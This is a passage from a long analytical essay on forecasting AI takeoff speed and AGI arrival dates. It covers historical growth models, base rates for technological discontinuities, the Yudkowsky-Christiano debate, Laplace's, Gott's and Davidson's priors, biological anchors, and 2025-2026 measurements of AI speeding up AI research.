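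Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The four-term model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-phase model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it dated the industrial transition forty years too late. But it estimated the new doubling time at 6.4 years, very close to the estimate from the full data. Hanson concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates. However, the world economy has not yet grown that fast, so the close match shows only that later data didn't change the model's estimate.

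The predicted dates are unreliable. If the industrial phase had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next phase would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Comparing the industrial phase with the growth of brains gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

Other people see no separate phases. In *Hyperbolic growth*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each successive doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On this reading, growth has been accelerating all along, and a takeoff would continue the trend. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gave population figures that look similar. Annual growth was about 0.02% between 10,000 and 3000 BC and rose in each later period listed, reaching 0.41% between 1700 and 1820.

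Hanson also tried fitting a single hyperbola, a curve of continuous acceleration. Its average error was 10%, and it predicted infinite output in 2004. This counts against the simplest version of continuous acceleration, though his three-phase model has eight adjustable numbers, which make a close fit easier.

Recent growth doesn't fit continuous acceleration well either. Christiano's list ends with a doubling that took 20 years and another that had already taken longer. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Someone who uses the period since 1900 as the reference class will expect growth to continue at about that rate.

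A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built an elaborate model of long-run growth, wrote that fancy mathematics may add little to verbal debate because the data are so bad. He also warned that any curve will fit if people call every departure from it an error.

### Counting jumps in technology

The history of technology has many more cases than economic history. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a study by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Katja Grace and three colleagues looked for times when a technology suddenly improved far more than its past trend suggested, hoping to learn how likely such a jump is in AI.

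The researchers began with candidate discontinuities that they knew about, found online or received as suggestions. For each, they looked for a measurable quantity with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then decided what the previous rate of progress had been and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. Suppose a quantity was growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity moderate if it was 10 to 100 years, large if it was more, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

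*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. According to Grace, each of the ten events advanced some measure of progress by more than another century of the old trend would have.

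The base rate depends on whether one counts trends, data points or years. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had a large, robust discontinuity. But such jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points, and the average trend had one about every thousand years. At that rate, a trend has about a 3% chance of one in any given 30 years.

These figures are probably all too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They call 32% an upper bound at best. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts instead from 50 technologies and finds 12 with a "big" discontinuity. If a closer look confirmed that a third of these were large and robust, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the post suggests that even this may be too high.

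The kind of measurement matters too. Of the 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, 11 had large discontinuities. Another six trends measured something closer to what people wanted from the product, such as cotton ginned per day, and none had a large discontinuity. Someone can build a much taller tower by deciding to spend the money, but it is harder to make a product suddenly much more useful when many people are already trying to. Six trends is a small sample, though, and if 30% of such trends had large discontinuities, a sample of six would still contain none about 12% of the time.

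Two of the case studies were about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs had no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also had none in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that greatly reduced errors, won the main competition. However, the trend for image recognition was extrapolated from only two earlier years of competition data.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes the results hard to apply to AI. The Eiffel Tower counted as a jump of about 10,000 years because the height record had grown so slowly before it. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a ten-year jump would be a million-fold improvement. A two-year jump would be a sixteen-fold improvement, which might be enough to transform the world, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump.

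A takeoff could also happen without any jump, if progress became much faster. AI Impacts noticed several changes of this kind. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of the compound YBCO in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. These changes resemble Hanson's transitions more than sudden jumps do, but AI Impacts did not set out to count them.

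### Christiano's doubling criterion

Predictions of a "slow" or "fast" takeoff are hard to check, so in 2018 Christiano proposed a definition based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He predicted a slow takeoff, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one as well. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, several times the world economy's usual rate, so a slow takeoff by this definition could be over in less than a decade. Christiano expected people to see its effects well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

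*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, examines whether past growth met the same condition, that whenever output doubled in n years, it had already doubled in 4n years or less. The paper reports two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less, though the records are sparse. Both exceptions date from the early history of farming, while the Industrial Revolution met the condition. So of the two economic transitions in Hanson's series, the one to farming was fast by this definition and the one to industry was slow.

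Whether a takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion depends on how quickly AI output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats total output as the sum of human and AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling occurs when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, so the total almost doubled, and a little human growth would complete the doubling. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is 50, and the total has grown by half in the previous four years. By the criterion, the first takeoff is slow and the second is fast, though both would feel sudden to people living through them.

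Hanson's forecast is fast by this test. In his 2041 scenario, output eventually doubles every 2.3 weeks. Putting the scenario's numbers into his own formula gives growth of roughly 50% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Hanson and Christiano both use the history of growth to argue against a single AI suddenly overtaking the world, but they give different answers to the question Christiano designed to separate the two sides.

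Some critics doubt that world output is the right thing to measure. A commenter under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* preferred the output of the most advanced countries, where growth would probably speed up first. Yudkowsky made the more basic objection that regulation and slow institutions would keep AI from affecting output much until it was powerful enough to get around them. For example, approval and production cause most of the delay in supplying a new vaccine, so designing it in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up supply. He expected the economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until the world suddenly ended.

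### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speed in September 2021, partly on Discord. Christiano argued that a cruder version of any technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. He expected that before anyone built an incredibly powerful AI, a slightly worse one would already have almost as large an effect. He thought this reasoning had an excellent historical record.

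Yudkowsky agreed that cruder versions come first but argued that they have much less effect, and that a predecessor can contain 95% of the technology and achieve almost nothing. He asked for an example of an earlier company with most of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, or a currency from a year before Bitcoin with a tenth as many transactions. He thought Christiano had assumed without argument that the natural reference class was competitive manufacturing, where many small gains add up to steady improvement. Yudkowsky's own comparisons included humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes.

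Yudkowsky also complained that there was "an argument from ignorance" at the core of Christiano's essay, which he said treats smooth progress as the default whenever nobody knows how a process works. In 2008 he had used ignorance himself, to reject the assumption that a takeoff would last a familiar length of time. His complaint is fair if nothing else supports the default of smooth progress, but AI Impacts' counts give it some support. Yudkowsky's list shows that progress is not always smooth, but it can't supply a competing rate because he chose the cases for being sudden.

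Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump in progress to increased spending. Individual programmers had built many of the earlier Go programs, and then a large laboratory took over and spent far more. He estimated that the jump was worth only a few years of progress. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expected companies to be investing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, which would leave few cheap improvements to discover suddenly. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on research leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive system might come from an unusual area of the field where nobody had yet invested much.

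Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what happens when AI starts to do AI research. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and then to take about a year, not a few weeks, to double its impact. Yudkowsky replied with his old point that much changes when k passes one. He also doubted that anyone could measure the overall speed of AI progress.

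Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Nuclear weapons

Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept nuclear weapons as a case of sudden progress. Christiano called them the biggest exception to his rule of gradual progress, while Yudkowsky thought they showed what can happen when a technology crosses a threshold. AI Impacts found that they increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

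The jump may disappear if explosives are compared by energy released per unit of cost. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that early nuclear weapons did better than conventional explosives on this measure, though its data on this are weak. Weight would matter most to a government that wanted to destroy a city with a single aeroplane, but a government that wanted the most destruction for its money might have noticed much less of a change at first.

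People also disagree about where the suddenness came from. In the discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one person argued that physics only partly explained it, since engineers also had to learn to produce uranium and plutonium on a large scale. Another replied that people can make almost any historical jump disappear by choosing a convenient measure and period.

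Both points are right. Production of the material was gradual, but the material became militarily useful suddenly, because a mass of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction doesn't work as a nuclear bomb at all. Yudkowsky made the same point about Fermi's reactor. An hour before the pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power.

Physicists could explain the threshold for a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had built a bomb. Christiano said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast AI takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be discontinuous. This seems like the right standard, because one exception among many technologies doesn't raise the base rate much, but knowing that AI has a similar threshold would be a good reason to set the base rate aside. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison between humans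 and chimpanzees reveals such a threshold. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, so they will not pass up a large, easy gain.

### What would count as a fair test

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about the method in 2008. Hanson wanted people to explain AI with abstractions that had already worked on past data. He opened the debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky with the example of tools that "aid" other tools. One type of tool aids another if people use the first while improving the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle, and some sets of tools are especially good at improving one another. Economists can look for such circles in past industries and see how growth responded. An abstraction that applies only to future AI can't be checked this way, and it is very easy to invent one that sounds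 convincing.

Yudkowsky replied that abstractions can fit the past without determining what happens in a new case. For example, two of Hanson's own models have almost the same error, but one gives a next doubling time of two weeks and the other gives four years. Yudkowsky also considered human history a biased sample because human brains hardly changed during it, a bias that a larger sample of the same kind would not remove.

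However, his own view still needs to be tested. If the past can't determine how fast a self-improving AI would be, it can't show that the AI would be fast, and his own examples come from the past. The objection justifies a wider range of forecasts, but shifting that range towards a hard takeoff requires a theory with its own evidence.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson offers two predictions that would test his model. He predicts that within a century or so the economy will shift to doubling every month or faster, and that the shift will take no more than about five years. He also expects evidence to show that the foraging era was one long phase of fairly smooth growth in human capabilities, apart from temporary disasters. Archaeological evidence of long stagnation followed by sudden bursts would count against the model, though he admits that the data for that period are poor.

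Christiano asked Yudkowsky for predictions about the next few years. He objected that Yudkowsky kept describing new AI systems as surprises for gradualists without saying beforehand what he himself expected. One possible subject for a prediction was Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which was new in 2021. Christiano expected its value to start small and then grow steadily, perhaps doubling every year. Yudkowsky suggested a bet that Christiano would win if income from Codex followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier. But he worried that competition could hold prices down while the tool's value jumped, so income might not reflect the jump.

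Yudkowsky thought his theory was clearest about what happens after an AI is well beyond human ability, and he made few firm predictions about the years before that. He thought a fair argument had to include a concrete story of an AI that could double the world economy over four years but could not build something far more powerful in that time. He also still wanted the explicit curves he had asked for in 2013.

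The closest Christiano and Yudkowsky came to a usable bet was over whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before AI ended the world. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky doubted it and wanted to exclude a rebound from a recession. He said that such a year would look to him like the beginning of Christiano's scenario if AI had clearly caused the growth. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could win the bet only once the world was ending.

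## Base rates and wide priors for the arrival date

Forecasters can also use base rates and wide priors to estimate when takeoff will start, though they have even less data than for its speed. AI research began as a field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and general intelligence has been one of its main aims ever since. By a demanding definition, nobody has achieved it yet. A forecaster who knows only this has a record of seventy years without a success.

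### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the past frequency is 100%. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and he initially treated every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the frequency we would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations.

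If each year of AI research is a trial, seventy trials have failed. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives one success in 72 trials, so the chance of human-level AI in the next year is 1.4%. After n failures, the chance of a success within the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), which gives 12% for the next ten years and 50% for the next 71.

Someone could instead count each year of work by one researcher as a trial. The rule then gives a probability of almost exactly 50% for the period in which total effort doubles, however long that takes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, cites a count in which the number of AI papers grew by 11.4% a year for two decades. If cumulative effort grows at that rate, it doubles in six to seven years, and the rule gives 10% for the next year and 66% for the next ten.

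The two calculations use the same record and rule, but they give 12% and 66% for the same decade because they use different clocks. Neither supports confidence in a particular year, since no single year has a probability above 1.4% on the first clock or 10% on the second. That part of the antiprediction holds on both clocks, but a claim about the whole decade depends on which clock is used.

The second clock assumes that the millionth year of work is as likely to succeed as the tenth, but ideas may get harder to find. Davidson preferred to count each 1% increase in the total years of work as a trial. A field that grows at a steady rate then has the same number of trials every year, as it does if we count calendar years.

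More seriously, Laplace's rule was far too optimistic in 1956. With one-year trials, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month. The rule leaves out our knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson, who later co-wrote the Forethought report on software progress, tried to add that knowledge back. While at Open Philanthropy, he wanted to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

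He replaced Laplace's 50% for the first trial with a much lower number. If the first year has a chance of 1 in N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1 in (N + n). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting it to 300 is the same as using Laplace's rule as if AI research had already failed for 298 years before 1956.

To choose N, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year |
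|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field set out to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | 1 in 300 (cautious) or 1 in 50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | A high figure would predict too many successes per decade | Below 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1 in 130 |
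| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures falls each year | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considered the first reference class the most relevant, though his list contains only successes, which he had to allow for. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak, favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and settled on about 1 in 300.

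He also had to decide when to start counting failures. One option is 2000. Computing power comparable to the brain's had become affordable by then, so earlier failures may be weak evidence. Other options are 1650, around when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols, and 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. The table shows the resulting chance of AGI by 2036, estimated as of the end of 2020.

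| Chance in the first year | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The last column gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a twentieth-century year. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the resulting probability then rose to about 3%.

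The starting date matters less in the lower rows because someone who expects AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. Davidson concluded that the failures since 1956 are not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Someone who puts the probability much below 5% must be relying mainly on an expectation, formed before anyone tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

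His choice of what to count made a larger difference. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years. It was 8% when he counted increases in researcher-years, because AI research had grown faster than American research as a whole. It was 15% when he counted increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system, partly because a late starting date makes more sense for that measure. He averaged the three, assigned 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

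A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual explanation of the method, called it useless. The commenter didn't think anyone could identify a "first trial" of AGI, let alone give it a sensible probability that also bears on all later trials. Davidson answers that the same formulas describe a spread-out distribution over the total time or effort AGI will take, which a person can judge directly without believing in the trials. This answers the objection to the mathematics, but the distribution still needs a centre, which comes from the reference classes.

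A constant chance per trial is also unrealistic if AGI requires several achievements in sequence. Davidson modeled such sequences and found that the chance of AGI per year starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly falls. After a few decades, the results were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain can't rule out that only one is left.

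### What has overtaken the estimate

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on research inputs and the news that AGI had not arrived, and asked what that person should believe. The person would not know what AI systems learned to do after 2020. If the first-year chance of AGI is 1 in 300 and each calendar year counts as one trial, the period from 2020 to 2026 adds six failures, which lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The chance for the next ten years is 2.6%.

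Davidson acknowledged that his method leaves out how close researchers are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI systems have improved so much since then that it is no longer obvious whether the figures should be raised or lowered.

One of his inputs is also out of date. He cautiously assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, on hardware a hundred times cheaper per operation than in 2020. That would allow about 2,200 times the computation used to train GPT-3. By Eth and Davidson's figure, developers had already used more than 300 times GPT-3's computation by early 2025. On a logarithmic scale, that is three quarters of the growth he allowed for over sixteen years, reached in less than five. His more aggressive assumption, a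 run costing $100 billion, still allows for much more growth.

### Predicting from present age

J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, proposed an even simpler method that uses only how long something has lasted. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. At the start of that half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. He therefore gave even odds that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

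AI research has gone seventy years without producing human-level AI. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance that this period will last between 23 and 210 more years, and a 95% chance that it will last between 1.8 and 2,730. It gives a 12.5% chance that the period will end in the next ten years, almost the same as Laplace's rule when each calendar year counts as a trial. The two rules nearly agree because they rely on similar priors. Laplace's assumptions imply that the first success comes on trial T with probability 1/(T(T + 1)), which is close to 1/T² when T is large. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) showed that Gott's predictions require a prior proportional to 1/T².

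Caves, a physicist, thought that Gott had confused two situations. If we pick a dog without regard to its age, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of its life. Once we learn that the dog is twelve, the random timing no longer matters. We should then use what we know about how long dogs live and rule out lifespans below twelve, whereas Gott's rule would still give the dog an even chance of reaching 24.

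Caves compiled a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, on each of the six that were over ten. Gott would win a bet if the dog lived to twice its age at the time. According to Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, Gott replied that he didn't do bets, and all six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, so he would have lost every bet.

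Caves accepted the rule for cases where nobody can identify any relevant timescale, which he thought were rare. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for a century, so the rule gave even odds that they would go roughly another century without a title. But careers and club ownership change much faster than that. If all thirty clubs had equal chances each year, the probability of 99 more years without a title was only 3.5%. The Cubs won the World Series in 2016.

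Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the weaker claim that greater age often makes a longer future more likely, even if Gott's exact numbers are wrong. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two, one that has been shooting for ten minutes and another that has been shooting for years. Seeing the second one stop at that moment would be more surprising. They also argue that Caves's criticism depends on his own assumption about how the things we might observe are distributed through time, and that someone could reasonably apply the scale-free prior directly to things that already exist.

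However, one of Monton and Kierland's two restrictions on the argument is that the observer must not have arrived at a special moment. A wedding guest can't conclude after one minute that the marriage will probably end soon, because guests are invited to see it begin. People ask when AI will arrive partly because AI is advancing quickly, so 2026 may not be a random moment either. A commenter under *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, argued that people interested in AI timing become more numerous as AI approaches. If their number grows exponentially, the typical one lives one doubling time before AI arrives. This again involves a choice of clock, which here counts observers instead of years or research effort.

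The age of the field can lengthen or shorten the expected wait for AGI, depending on the prior. Seventy years without AGI suggest a long wait if they mainly show that the problem is hard. If researchers have spent those years completing steps that AGI requires, the expected wait should shorten as they continue, just as an adult's remaining life expectancy falls with age. We can't tell which is true from the field's age alone.

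### Biological anchors

Caves advises looking for timescales, so a forecaster might ask how long it will be before someone can afford the computation that AGI requires. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, built her 2020 model around this question. Using biology as a guide, she estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Her anchors ranged from the computation one brain performs while growing up, around 10²⁴ operations, to all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution, around 10⁴¹. She put most of the weight between these, on training a neural network comparable to the brain. She then projected better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets to estimate when someone could afford the training.

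According to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but Eth and Davidson later estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months.

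*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) attacks the whole approach in an imaginary dialogue. In the opening, set in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec projects strong AI for about 2010 from the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky's character replies that the brain also runs on 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that matching the brain on one quantity is no basis for predicting a date. As in 2008, Yudkowsky argues that the hardware requirement depends on the designers' understanding, and he adds that they will learn the requirement only when they are close to building AGI. He thinks people can predict that AGI will arrive eventually, but almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away.

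Yudkowsky also suspected that such models produce whatever date sounds respectable. He cited the writer Charles Platt's joke that strong AI is always thirty years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. The similarity is a reason to be suspicious of the model, but it doesn't identify an error in it.

Commenters thought the dialogue was unfair to Moravec. Christiano pointed out that Moravec had expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach the same power by 2030. Christiano read this as a prediction of major effects between those dates. Another commenter found "human equivalence in 40 years" in the same book, which would mean 2028.

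Shulman gave the main defence of Cotra's method. He argued that computing power for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour by only a few, so computing power probably explained more of the progress. He added that forecasts based on inputs do fairly well by the low standards of technology forecasting, and that a rough model of the most important input is better than no model, since people can at least see its assumptions and change them.

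Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected that computing power can't replace ideas. She asked whether a 1960s chatbot like ELIZA could match GPT-3 on a computer of any size. Christiano's figures for chess support both of them. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation, and modern hardware with much less than a thousandth. But the old algorithms can't reach modern strength on any practical hardware.

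Another commenter replied to Shulman that the next best source of evidence may still be a bad one, which is a fair warning about precise medians. The model later proved more useful than Yudkowsky's criticism suggested, because its explicit assumption about algorithms let people see what had changed and revise the date. But the revision also shows that a mistake in one assumption can move the median by a decade or more.

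### Humbali's argument for a later median

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character named Humbali defends Cotra's late median by appealing to humility. Yudkowsky puts more probability on the years before 2050 than Cotra does, so he concentrates more of it in each of those years and his distribution has lower entropy. Humbali infers that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy by spreading probability further into the future, which makes the median later.

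Yudkowsky replies that this argument proves too much. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so Gott's rule suggests that someone who claimed to know nothing else could expect to wait about another 50,000. The resulting distribution is far more spread out than Cotra's, but it gives AGI only about a 2% chance of arriving within 1,000 years. Humbali admits that anyone who announced such a figure would sound overconfident. He then claims instead that nobody can realistically be much more uncertain than a median of thirty years, with the probability spread over the next century.

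But this defines ignorance by his own forecast. He first measured entropy on a scale of ordinary years, and when the result was absurd, he switched to a *reference measure* that matched what he already believed. Yudkowsky is right to reject the argument, but his reply doesn't support an early date, and he gives few dates of his own. *Biological Anchors* mentions only that he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

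### When doubt moves the centre

A forecaster who becomes less certain about when AGI will arrive, but keeps the same median, should worry more about very early dates and be more open to late ones. Suppose someone's median estimate is ten years, with a 50% chance that AGI takes between five and twenty, and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale describes their view. They decide that they were overconfident and widen the 50% range to between 2.5 and forty years. Their median is still ten years, but the chance of AGI within two years rises from 6% to 22%, as does the chance that it takes more than fifty.

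Forecasters who widen their range on a scale of ordinary years can't stretch it equally in both directions, because AGI can't arrive in the past. Most of the added probability therefore goes to distant dates, and the median moves later. Humbali has this shift in mind, but it comes from the choice of scale, and calling it humility doesn't justify that choice.

Doubt about a forecast can also move the median if it gives weight to another forecast. Suppose someone has a median of ten years and assumes the same chance of AGI every year. If they allow a 30% chance that their model is wrong, and use Gott's rule in that case, their median rises to about fifteen years because Gott's median is seventy. With a starting median of 200 years, the same doubt lowers it to about 156. The direction depends on where the fallback forecast is centred, and that centre needs evidence, such as Davidson's reference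 classes, just as any other forecast does.

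## Measurements: how much AI now speeds up AI research

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had to guess how much AI would help people improve AI. By 2026 AI developers were using their own systems for much of their research, so they and outside researchers could start to measure the effect.

People often confuse three things: the share of the work that AI does, how much faster research goes as a result, and whether that gain leads to further gains. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time, and an AI starts doing all the coding instantly. The AI now does half the work, and the team is twice as fast. But if the next AI the team builds can only help with coding, it won't make the team any faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that AI doing more of the work does not demonstrate sustained improvement.

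### Task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on this curve is 50%. An AI with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only minutes.

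In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) gave doubling times for several periods.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR corrected its method in March, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts it at about 3.5 months and cautions that METR measures only coding tasks, where developers work especially hard to improve performance.

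METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best systems. Anthropic noted that METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. When an AI succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most of the tasks. The estimate then depends on a few very long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. So the horizons can't show whether progress sped up again later in 2026.

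They also don't show what caused the earlier acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, but attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A good idea like this can speed up progress even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

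### Developers with and without AI

METR also tested directly whether AI makes programmers faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well and randomly chose, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

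In its February progress report, METR (2026) gave newer data from a larger trial it had started in August 2025. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for some of their tasks. Those who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought these figures understated the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the trial.

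The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. But the trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which matters because much of the later evidence comes from asking them. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

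### The share of the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates tasks in AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the levels that matter most at present. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

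To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned its automation level.

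Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an error in how Claude assesses its own role would affect the whole index. The scale also has discrete levels. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4, and the index would rise much faster than Claude's usefulness.

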